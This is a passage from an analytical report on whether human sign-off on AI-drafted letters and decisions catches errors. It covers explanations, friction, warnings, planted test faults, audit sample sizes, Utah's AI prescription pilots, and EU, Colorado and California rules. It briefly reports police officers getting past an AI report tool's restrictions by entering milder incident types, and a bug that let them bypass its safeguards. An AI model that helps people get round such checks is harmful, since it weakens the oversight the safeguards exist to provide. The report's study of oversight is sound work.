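Two other studies found that explanations helped people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. When the AI was wrong, 27.5% of those who saw only its answer still got the question right, compared with 47.5% of those who also saw its explanation. Overall, people who saw explanations scored 72.5%, and those who saw only answers scored 48.5%. The published figures imply that the AI was right 60% of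 the time, so only the people who saw explanations did better than they would have by copying its answers.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians, including radiologists, AI diagnoses in different formats. Results were 7.2% better with step-by-step reasoning than with a diagnosis alone, and 9.7% better than with a list of alternative diagnoses, which suggests that the list was no better than no explanation.

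These results are compatible if explanations help people who can check the steps. A logic question gives readers everything they need to test an argument, and a radiologist can compare each step with the scan. A member of the public who reads that a mole has an irregular border can't tell whether it is irregular enough to matter, and nobody can look up whether a health project is promising. This account comes from comparing different experiments, and no single study has tested it, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports it. In its experiments, explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, but less so when the explanations contained inconsistencies, which people can notice only if they follow the reasoning.

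Vague explanations may be the most dangerous. In the skin cancer study, non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic (MIT IMES, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). The flag "the stated reason appears inconsistent with the claimant's overall record" sounds authoritative but gives the caseworker nothing to check. A caseworker can confirm or refute "The software found no request for payslips" in a minute.

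Making an AI's explanations less persuasive may not be enough to improve decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of varying persuasiveness in a large experiment. Whichever version people saw, they relied on the AI somewhat more than people who saw no explanation, but were no more accurate overall.

An office should also print the reason for a flag on the flag itself, so that the caseworker sees it without having to click a "why?" button. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which people acting as loan officers often chose not to find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another.

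### Asking for the reviewer's own view first

Xu and colleagues tested whether it helps to form a view before seeing the AI's. Half of their participants made their own diagnosis first. The other half saw the AI's prediction first, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden.

By the end, the two groups were equally accurate. But seeing the AI first seemed to make more people defer fully to it, meaning they were right only when the AI was. Among doctors who saw written explanations, the share who did so rose by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for asking people first, but the evidence looks weak. Each group had only about 19 doctors, so 19 points is three or four people, and each doctor saw only two or three wrong predictions. The increase among the public could have been due to chance.

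Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't fully protect people from misjudging it, either. Bo and colleagues had everyone answer first, then showed them advice that was wrong half the time. On the logic questions, accuracy rose from 36% to 46%, but it would have reached 62% if people had always known when to switch to the AI's answer and when to keep their own.

In the benefits office, the caseworker could note the reason for the decision, the amount and the deadline from the case file before opening the letter. If this took a minute per letter, it would take nearly half the day for all 200 letters, but only about 23 minutes for the 23 or so that the software flags each day. The software would have to hold back both the letter and the text of the flag until the caseworker had made the note.

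A flag can also give evidence without a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes an earlier study in which this approach improved decisions without taking longer. For Ms Hart's letter, the flag could list the missing payslips as evidence that she refused and the missing request as evidence that she didn't. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people used evidence more when it was presented this way than when it came with a recommendation. But when the evidence supported the wrong decision, many people followed it, so the software still has to select evidence fairly.

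### Required reasons, delays and what they cost

Some designs add friction, which means they deliberately make it harder to accept the AI's output. In one version tested by Bo and colleagues, the AI gave its reasoning but left out the final answer, so people had to work it out. They were better at resisting wrong advice but took significantly longer, and in a bean-estimation task they were also less willing to use good advice.

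Requiring a written reason is another form of friction. The law students in Nielsen and colleagues' experiment had to write at least 20 characters to explain their opinion of each complaint, and they wrote about 160 on average. So people will write more than the minimum, at least when they have only three documents to review and are paid $20. Because every student had to give a reason, the experiment doesn't show whether this improved their judgement.

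If a caseworker had to write a reason for dismissing each flag, and each reason took 45 seconds, the 98 false flags in 1,000 letters would take about an hour and a quarter. After the first few dozen, many people would paste in "checked, OK".

Requiring a reason for only one choice can push caseworkers toward the other. A caseworker who has to justify dismissing a flag but not accepting it will find it easier to change the letter, even if it was sound. If rejecting a draft requires a reason and approving it doesn't, they will be tempted to approve, much as participants in the emissions experiment accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected. Asking for similar effort either way, perhaps one click on a short list of reasons, would avoid this.

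An enforced delay is simpler. Bo and colleagues cite earlier research on AI advice in which delays and other friction made people think harder about a task. Nobody seems to have tested a delay on people reviewing AI drafts.

How much time a delay adds depends on when it happens. A compulsory 30-second pause after reading each letter would take 100 minutes a day, almost a quarter of the caseworker's time. Disabling the "approve" button for the first 45 seconds would delay only people who hadn't read the letter properly, because even someone who reads 300 words a minute needs a full minute for a 300-word letter. Those people could still get around it by opening ten letters at once and waiting for all the buttons to become active.

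Friction can also irritate people. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment had a lower opinion of advice when its uncertain words were shaded. Staff who dislike a tool may avoid it, for example by copying the draft into another program that doesn't show the flags. An office should watch for such workarounds before adding more friction.

Rewards and feedback are an alternative. The *Scientific American* article *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that when researchers at the Wharton School paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback on each one, both measures made people less likely to follow a faulty AI, but neither solved the problem.

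### General and specific warnings

Many AI tools carry a permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes. Because the notice appears on every letter, it doesn't help the caseworker choose which ones to check. If 2% of letters are faulty, the notice is relevant to 2% of the letters it appears on, compared with 14% for the flags in the earlier example.

Teaching people about AI's general limits may not help much either. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), some secondary school students read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not reduce that rate.

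A more specific warning led students to check ChatGPT's summaries more often, but not its maths. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students who read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check the AI's work on that task. The warning had no significant effect on the maths problems, where few students checked.

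Both warnings named a specific weakness, but that was not enough. Some students told the researchers they had trusted AI's mathematical ability from the start, and some said the time limit had kept them from checking. Chi Vu, one of the researchers, thinks these pressures overrode the warning. A caseworker with 50 seconds to check each letter would be under similar pressure, so an office that adds a warning should also allow time to act on it.

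General warnings sometimes work. Some participants in Bo and colleagues' study saw a standard reminder to verify the AI's advice, placed below each piece of advice. On the logic questions, this was the only one of the three designs that made people significantly better at telling when to follow the AI, and it worked better than the more sophisticated shading of uncertain words. It had no such effect on the bean estimates. Each person saw the reminder only four times, and the researchers expect people to start ignoring it with longer use.

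These experiments used different tasks, so they don't settle whether specific warnings work better than general ones. But a specific warning, such as "Check that the case notes contain this reason", can at least show the caseworker where to spend their time, unlike a general one such as "AI can make mistakes".

### Design rules

In the table, "tested" means people in an experiment checked AI-written text. None of these experiments took place in a benefits office.

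| Rule | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Show the source passage instead of an AI-written argument | Tested on AI drafts | People who saw passages detected wrong answers better than those who saw explanations |
| Show which parts of the source a summary leaves out | Tested on AI drafts | Guided layouts made checking faster and more accurate, but they also had other features |
| Warn about a particular kind of fault, and allow time to check for it | Tested on AI drafts, with mixed results | A warning worked for summaries but not for maths |
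| Use colour only if it has proved to mark real faults | Carried over from other fields | Red marks helped people who were comparing cars |
| For important drafts, ask for the reviewer's own view first | Carried over from other fields | Weak evidence from medical diagnosis |
| Require similar effort to approve and to reject | Carried over from other fields | People who had to correct rejected figures accepted more wrong ones |
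| State the possible harm, the next step and whom to call | Untested | |
| Disable approval when only a specialist can settle the flag | Untested | |
| Delay the "approve" button for less time than reading takes | Untested | |

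## Testing whether the review catches anything

A caseworker who checks every letter and one who approves them all unread leave almost identical records. If 2% of a day's 200 letters are faulty, the careful caseworker might stop three of the four faulty ones and approve 197 letters, while the other approves all 200. Both logs have 200 lines, each with a name, a time and a click, and a manager could easily attribute the difference of three to chance.

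### What the ordinary records show

The time a letter spends on screen can only show when a caseworker approved it too quickly to have read it. A caseworker who approves a 300-word letter after eight seconds has skipped most of it. One who approves it after ten minutes may have checked the case notes or taken a phone call. If managers start to judge staff by this figure, staff will learn to leave letters open.

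Edit rates have a similar weakness. An officer can meet the minimum-change requirement in Axon's police report tool without correcting anything, for example by deleting an accurate paragraph. A department can also make the requirement advisory, so that the officer sees a pop-up but can still submit the report.

Rejection rates combine three unknowns:

share of letters stopped = prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

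The log gives only the total. In these invented cases, the caseworker stops about 5% of letters each time.

| What is happening | Prevalence | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Residual fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many faults, and the caseworker catches half | 10% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Few faults, and a fussy caseworker catches them all | 1% | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| The caseworker stops every twentieth letter without reading any | 10% | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |

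Logs are better for finding workarounds. By default, Axon's tool won't draft reports about felonies or arrests. If an officer is blocked and then enters a milder incident type to get a draft, the log shows both requests. But departments can remove the block, and *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon executives as saying that many were "rapidly turning off the restrictions".

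### Planting known faults

To measure the catch rate, the office needs letters that it knows are faulty. It can make some by planting seeded errors.

Someone other than the reviewers, perhaps an analyst in the audit team, should take a letter that has passed a careful check and introduce one fault of a kind the office has found in real letters. They might change the appeal deadline, describe missing payslips as a refusal to provide them, or delete the paragraph about the hardship payment. A second person then confirms that the change is a real fault and that a caseworker could find it with the documents available.

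The analyst can put the fault into a real letter or add a dummy letter with its own case file. Altered real letters look more natural, but a claimant could receive one by mistake. Dummies are safer but take longer to make, and reviewers may recognize one by its thin case file. The analyst should place test letters at random times of day and keep them rare. Two dummies a day would raise the share of faulty letters only from 2% to about 3%, or six in 202.

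The staff should know that the office alters some letters to test the review, but not which ones. Testing them in secret would damage trust, and they would find out anyway.

No planted fault may reach a claimant, so the software must hold every letter containing one, whatever the caseworker clicks. It then deletes the dummy letters and restores the correct wording in real ones, keeping the caseworker's other edits. Before the day's post goes out, the number of faults removed should match the number planted. If it doesn't, no post goes out until someone finds the missing fault.

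Caseworkers should get feedback as soon as they decide, with the fault and the evidence against it on screen. Airports already use similar feedback. Their software projects pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies screeners immediately when they spot a fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend further training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

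Suppose caseworkers catch 28 of 40 planted faults, or 70%. If n is the number planted, the 95% interval is roughly

catch rate ± 1.96 × √[catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / n]

which gives 56% to 84%. To halve that margin, the office would need 160 faults, which would take 80 working days at two a day.

The average also depends on which faults the analyst chose. Suppose the 40 consisted of ten of each kind.

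| Planted fault | Caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | 10 |
| Address of a closed office | 8 |
| Reason that the case notes don't support | 7 |
| Missing paragraph about the hardship payment | 3 |

If 70% of real faults are omissions and the other kinds make up 10% each, the catch rate for real faults is only 46%. The individual results are also very uncertain. An exact calculation is better than the formula above for small numbers, and it gives a range of 7% to 65% for the true rate when three out of ten faults are caught, so an office shouldn't discipline anyone on the basis of ten letters.

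The test also needs to measure how often caseworkers reject sound letters, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted fault. A second person can check a sample of the rejected letters without knowing which contained planted faults.

### What a squirrel can test

Axon's optional absurd sentences, such as the one about trained squirrels, are seeded errors that can fail to measure whether an officer read the report. The tool blocks any report that still contains one, so an officer who hasn't read the report can press "submit", see the error message and skim for the absurd sentence. The guide's list of log entries doesn't include blocked submissions, so a department can't find out how many officers missed the sentence the first time.

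Few departments seem to want even this check. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". EFF also found that Axon had told a Colorado police department about a bug that let officers get around the tool's safeguards on at least three occasions.

An officer who leaves in a sentence about squirrels almost certainly didn't read it. But removing it shows only that the officer looked at that sentence, because anyone can tell it is false without the recording or any memory of the incident. Officers need one of those to catch a plausible error, such as a report that a victim refused transport when nobody had offered any. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants would have looked like good reviewers if the test had used only muddled digits, even though they missed most of the errors that broke the rules.

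### Do planted faults make people more attentive?

Planted faults might also reduce the low-prevalence effect by making faults seem less rare. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, describe seven earlier attempts by one team to help people find rare targets in pictures, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of pictures with frequent targets, accompanied by feedback, increased the share of rare targets people found, but they also increased false alarms.

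*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants looked at 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, and received no feedback. Between these images, they saw ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and did receive feedback. Participants then missed no more targets in the ordinary images than in the bursts. But their sensitivity stayed about the same, so they had mainly become readier to report a target. Two later studies, one of laboratory staff who screen for cervical cancer and one of airport screeners, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. However, the effect wears off within a few dozen images, and the bursts in the first experiment added 40% to the work.

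*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested whether spreading the targets out works as well. In the first of its four experiments, 102 students looked for a T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained one. About half also did a version with 50 extra screens mixed in. These always contained a T, and the students got feedback on them. The rest did a version with a single burst instead. Both methods helped students find more Ts on the ordinary screens, and false alarms stayed at around 2% or less.

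The improvement was modest. In the fourth experiment, the share of targets that students found rose from 69% to 74%. The improvement also depended on what the researchers had planted. When students were looking for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the target planted most often, which may explain the difference.

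If the same happens with text, planting only wrong deadlines would make caseworkers better at catching wrong deadlines but not invented reasons. Planting absurd sentences about squirrels in police reports might even train officers to scan for nonsense.

Planted targets helped even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common. The researchers still recommend feedback, because students who received it found 75% of targets, while the others found 68%. But the feedback group seems to have done better even on the screens without planted targets, so feedback may not explain the difference.

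An office would need far more planted faults to improve attention this way than to measure it. At the same proportion as 50 screens among 250, the caseworker would get 40 faulty letters a day, which would add 84 minutes of work. Two a day can measure the catch rate but will probably do little to raise it. In real work, though, detection rates rose at airports that adopted the fake weapons compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners said the system made the job more engaging.

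Chen and Howe asked whether the additional work would be better spent on a second reader. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. The researchers compared a simplified version of this system with having one person read each image and use the time saved to read images with planted targets. The added images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants, mostly students, knew about the planted targets, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists about them.

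When participants looked for blurred discs meant to resemble tumours, the planted targets probably helped them find more of the real targets. But false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and participants got no better at telling whether a disc was present. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend the method for a clinical trial. For a caseworker with 196 sound letters a day, the same change would mean wrongly stopping about 39 of them instead of 14.

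False alarms may have stayed rare in the T experiments because a T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, whereas the blurred discs resembled the background. By analogy, planting wrong deadlines should cause few false alarms, since a caseworker can settle any doubt by counting the days, but planting slanted summaries could make caseworkers object to many fair ones.

A separate test can help an office decide whom to train. Peltier and Becker had 141 students search for targets that appeared either half the time or 10% of the time. Students who did well at the first task tended to do well at the second (a correlation of 0.67). If the same is true of reviewing letters, an hour spent on a batch in which half the letters have faults could identify weaker reviewers much sooner than planting two faults a day. The test would not measure their catch rate in ordinary work, which is probably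 lower.

### Auditing approved letters

Planted faults show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of problems somebody thought to plant. To find other problems, the office can have a second person recheck a random sample of approved letters against their case files, without a time limit. That person shouldn't know who approved a letter or whether the software flagged it.

A clean audit is reassuring only if it is large enough. If a share f of approved letters is faulty, the chance that k random letters are all sound is (1 − f)^k. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

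upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For large samples this is roughly 3/k. The last column of the table assumes ten minutes per letter.

| Letters audited, all sound | Upper limit on the fault rate | Auditor's time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 8 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 17 hours |
| 352 | 0.85% | 59 hours |
| 500 | 0.6% | 83 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 167 hours |

Lijo uses the same formula to work out when an office could stop checking drafts. In the earlier example, checking stopped being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts were faulty, and it takes 352 clean audits to show that the rate is that low. Those audits must cover the AI's drafts before any reviewer has corrected them, because an audit of approved letters would show only that the drafts and the review together work well.

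The formula applies only if the auditor finds no faulty letters. A single faulty letter in 100 raises the upper limit from 3.0% to 4.7%. The office must fix the sample size in advance, because an auditor who keeps going until there are 100 faultless letters in a row will eventually get them by luck. The count should restart after a software update, since the old letters came from a different system.

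Auditors miss faults too. If they find 80% of them, 100 clean audits give an upper limit of 3.7% on the fault rate. The office can measure the share that auditors find by planting faults in the audit sample.

An auditor can also estimate the catch rate for real faults. Suppose the auditor checks 500 drafts as the AI wrote them and finds 50 faulty, then checks 500 other letters after approval and finds 20 faulty. The fault rate falls from 10% to 4%, so the estimated catch rate is 60%. But the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 76%, which is wide given the work of 1,000 audits.

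It is better to compare the draft and approved version of the same 500 letters. If 50 drafts were faulty and caseworkers corrected 30 of them, the estimate is still 60%, but the interval narrows to between 46% and 74%. This takes little more than half the work, but is only possible if the office has kept the drafts.

### Utah's staged review

In Utah, Nolla Health, which offers acne treatment through an app, is running the first pilot in the United States to let an AI issue initial prescriptions. Physicians review the AI's work in three stages, with less human review as the pilot progresses (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) also describes these stages.

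| Stage | Review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician |

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, and no serious adverse events. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

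If none of 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients with none, the limit is 0.6%, or one in 167. That may be low enough for acne creams, but it would not be for more dangerous drugs. The first 100 patients also show little about how safe the AI is on its own, because two physicians will have stopped any prescription they thought unsafe. Some harm may also take longer than a few weeks to appear.

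The agreement target is also less precise than it looks. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Like any approval rate, the agreement rate would be highest if the physicians approved every prescription without reading it. The criteria ABC News reported include no test of the physicians. The company could have them choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice, or it could plant unsuitable prescriptions in the first stage, where nothing reaches a patient without approval.

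In the third stage, the protection depends on how many prescriptions the AI issues. With 1,000 a month, a physician reviews 100, and finding no errors puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3%. With 200 a month, the physician reviews only 20, and the limit is 14%. A fixed number of reviews per month would work better than a fixed percentage, at least until the company has many patients.

Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, raises the question of what the count should cover. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account, instead describes a check of the first 250 renewals in each class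 of drug.

If all 250 renewals were sound, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.2%. But 250 renewals across 192 drugs is little more than one per drug, so the AI could be wrong about one drug every time and still pass. Under Dinsmore's version, the 1.2% limit would apply to each class separately.

After about three months, physicians were still authorising every Doctronic renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated each disagreement between its AI and a clinician by medical risk, and none of the reported disagreements rated higher than "minor-to-moderate". These ratings are a useful addition to an agreement rate, which counts a harmless difference of opinion the same as a dangerous mistake. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But 11 of the 14 members of the state's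 medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the letter strongly recommended suspending the pilot.

### What the office has to keep

None of these tests is possible without a record of what the AI wrote and what the reviewer changed. In July 2025, EFF found that Axon's tool kept neither the AI's first draft nor any later version, and that the logs for a report showed little more than that the officer had requested a draft and signed. If a report contained a false statement, nobody could tell from the records whether the AI or the officer had written it. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want "more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

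Comparing drafts with final reports was technically possible. Axon described making this comparison as part of its own process in a June 2025 document about analysing officers' edits (Axon, 2025). EFF also found that the company tracked which reports officers had written with the tool, although police departments could not easily list them.

Some of this has changed, partly because California now requires police to keep first drafts. According to Axon's May 2026 guide, American police departments can now have the software keep the original draft. They can also produce a report on how all their officers use the tool, which EFF could not find a way to do. A department that keeps the drafts can then compare what the AI wrote with what the officer signed.

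But the new setting is off by default, and even when it is on, the software saves only the first draft, not the edited versions. It adds the absurd sentences after saving the draft, so the saved copy doesn't show which ones an officer had to find. It also doesn't keep the details that officers type or dictate before the AI starts writing. If the draft contains a claim that isn't in the recording, an auditor therefore can't tell whether the AI invented it or the officer supplied it.

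A benefits office that wants to test its own review would need to keep more than this.

| What the office wants to know | What it must keep |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI or the caseworker introduced a fault | The first draft, everything the caseworker gave the AI, and the approved letter |
| Whether the evidence supported the letter | The case file as it stood that day |
| Whether the caseworker caught a planted fault | The fault, its position, and the letter as the caseworker left it |
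| Whether a flag helped | The flag's wording and what the caseworker did next |
| Whether an update made the drafts worse | The software version behind each draft |
| Whether there was time to read the letter | When the caseworker opened and approved it |

Caseworkers shouldn't be able to see the list of planted faults. The software should start keeping these records before the first letter goes out, because if the office waits until someone complains, the drafts it needs will already be gone.

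## What a sign-off can guarantee

An office can work out how much protection a signature gives once it has planted faults to measure the share its reviewers catch and run an audit to measure how common faults are.

Suppose the benefits office sends 50,000 letters a year, which one caseworker can approve in 250 days at 200 a day. If 2% of the drafts are faulty, 1,000 faulty letters reach the caseworker. At a catch rate of 40%, the caseworker stops 400 and sends out the rest:

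50,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.40) = 600

Dividing by the 50,000 letters gives the residual fault rate, prevalence × (1 − catch rate), which is 1.2% here. This rate doesn't depend on the number of letters, so a small office with the same prevalence and catch rate has the same residual rate, although a larger office harms more people.

For Ms Hart, the signature means her letter has a 1.2% chance of containing a fault, instead of 2%. She can't tell whether hers is one of the 600 faulty letters, because those carry the same signature as the rest.

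The calculation also assumes that the caseworker never introduces a fault into a fault-free letter. If that happened in more than 0.8% of the 49,000 fault-free letters, the review would add more faults than the 400 it removes.

### What a second signature adds

Suppose a second caseworker rereads every approved letter and also catches 40% of the faults. If the two caseworkers' misses are unrelated, the second one catches 240 of the remaining 600 and 360 go out. In general, with n readers and a catch rate of h,

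residual fault rate = prevalence × (1 − h)ⁿ

This works only if the second reader is as likely to catch a fault the first reader missed as any other fault. But some faults are invisible to every reader. For example, no one can learn from Ms Hart's file that the Mill Street office has closed, and a clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language can't catch an interpreter's mistake.

If 30% of the faults are invisible in this way, 300 faulty letters will go out however many people sign them. The first caseworker's 400 catches must all come from the 700 visible faults, a catch rate of 57%. The second caseworker catches 57% of the 300 visible faults that remain and misses about 129, so about 429 faulty letters go out in total.

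| Readers | Faulty letters sent, if misses are unrelated | Faulty letters sent, if 30% of faults are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 360 | 429 |
| 3 | 216 | 355 |
| 4 | 130 | 324 |
| 10 | 6 | 300 |

The first row is the same in both columns, so an office that knows only its overall catch rate can't tell how much a second reader would help.

A second reader, at 2.1 minutes per letter, takes 1,750 hours a year. That works out to about seven hours for each additional fault caught if the two readers' misses are unrelated, and about ten if 30% of the faults are invisible to readers. In that second case, a third reader would take 24 hours for each additional fault caught.

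Readers can share blind spots even when every fault is visible. Suppose half the faults are easy, with a catch rate of 70%, and half are hard, with a catch rate of 10%. The average is still 40%, but two readers would both miss 45 of the 500 easy faults and 405 of the 500 hard ones, 450 in total. If m is the chance that one reader misses a particular fault, then

share of faults that two readers both miss = (average of m)² + variance of m

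The more faults vary in how hard they are to catch, the less a second sign-off helps. The variation can be large, as Beck and colleagues found with the errors they planted in emissions figures.

A second signature can also make each reader less careful, if each relies on the other to catch what they miss. Two readers who each catch 22.5% of the faults together catch no more than one reader who catches 40%, even if their misses are unrelated.

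### Finding out what reviewers share

Nobody seems to have measured how often two people reviewing AI drafts miss the same faults. An office could start by having two caseworkers check the same drafts separately and comparing what they find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

estimated number of faulty drafts = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

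If 1,000 drafts are faulty, each caseworker finds 400 of them, and their misses are unrelated, then both find the same 160 and the formula correctly gives 1,000. But if 300 of the drafts have faults that neither caseworker can see, each finds 400 of the other 700, and they have about 229 in common. The formula then gives 700, missing the 300.

Finding the invisible faults requires different evidence. An automatic check against a current list of offices would catch the Mill Street address. If such checks found half of the 300 invisible faults, the number of faulty letters sent would drop from 600 to 450, which is almost as good as adding a second reader and much cheaper. The office could also ask the claimant. Ms Hart knows whether anyone requested her payslips, but two caseworkers reading the same incomplete notes might never find out.

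### What the law requires in Europe

A law on human review can require that a person do the review, that the person be capable of doing it well, or that the review be shown to work. Most current rules require a capable person.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and override or stop it. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* points out that they must also stay alert to automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

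Article 14 requires a second sign-off in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two people must verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Working separately should keep them from relying on each other, but they may make the same mistake if both look at the same blurred image.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick law firm, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about public benefits. Even after that date, software that only words a decision someone has already made may be exempt, because the Act excludes some narrow procedural tasks.

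Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators have made clear that an organisation can't avoid this restriction by adding a token human review. The reviewer must be free to overturn the decision and know enough to assess the evidence behind it.

The UK relaxed its version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision counts as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it. Organisations can make such decisions more freely than in the EU, but they must let people contest them and ask for a person to intervene.

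Both the EU and UK rules apply to the decision, not to the letter announcing it. If a caseworker studied Ms Hart's file and decided to cut her payment, the decision was not automated, even if nobody read the AI's letter properly. But if software recommended the cut and the caseworker merely signed off on it, the office may have made an automated decision without realising it.

### Colorado's burden of proof

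The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines meaningful human review in more detail. People who lose out because of a decision that AI materially influenced can ask for such a review, as far as it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and understand the AI's limits and the main factors behind its output. They must consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". In Ms Hart's case, that evidence would include the case notes themselves, which a caseworker could hardly read in 50 seconds.

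Under rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November 2026, an organisation that tries to avoid the law by arguing that a person made the decision needs evidence. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. If an organisation reviews an AI-generated score, rank, classification or recommendation about someone before or during a decision, the rules presume that the output influenced the outcome.

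To rebut the presumption, the organisation can show that the decision-maker analysed substantial information other than the AI's output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. One example in the rules is a hiring manager who sees each candidate's AI score and also interviews everyone and reviews their work samples. Evidence of that review would probably rebut the presumption, but the presumption would stand if the manager simply hired the top name on the AI's list.

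An organisation can also point to decisions that went against the AI. These show that the reviewer was free to disagree, but not that the rejected outputs were wrong. The Los Angeles caseworkers rejected many correct suggestions, and each of those mistakes would look like evidence of independence. A careful reviewer with a very accurate system might have no disagreements to show.

The rules therefore require more than a signature as evidence that the review was genuine, but they don't require evidence that the review catches faults. The presumption only determines whether the law covers the tool, so an organisation that rebuts it hasn't shown that its decisions were right.

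Staney reports that if the law covers the tool, the organisation has 30 days to tell a rejected candidate what role the AI played. If the candidate asks for human review, the organisation must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without help from AI. An August draft of the regulations also required the reviewer to be independent when feasible, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

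A notice can mention a reviewer without revealing much about the review. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives an example in which a landlord tells a tenant that software scored them for a security deposit and that an employee reviews the score. The tenant would not learn from this whether the employee had ever changed a score.

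Many AI drafts fall outside the Colorado law. It exempts tools used solely to summarise or draft information for "human review of administrative processing", and it doesn't count communicating a decision as a consequential decision. It also exempts the use of AI to summarise information for human review, unless the system produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. Summary B of Ms Hart's appeal is slanted and could cause her to lose, but it contains no score or recommendation, so the office could argue that it is exempt.

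Business groups wanted the rules to cover less. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, proposed a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a person keeps full authority over the decision. Under that proposal, a caseworker with full authority and 50 seconds per letter might have been enough to exempt the tool. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months to comply or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. It also asked for an estimate of compliance costs (Crenshaw, 2026, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

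Colorado's rules are not yet final. A court has put enforcement of the law on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI, as Staney notes. Only the attorney general will then be able to enforce it, usually after giving an organisation 60 days to fix the problem.

### California's two tests

California's new privacy rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, restrict businesses that let AI make significant decisions without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the AI's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's law has no size limit and, unlike California's rules, covers public benefits.

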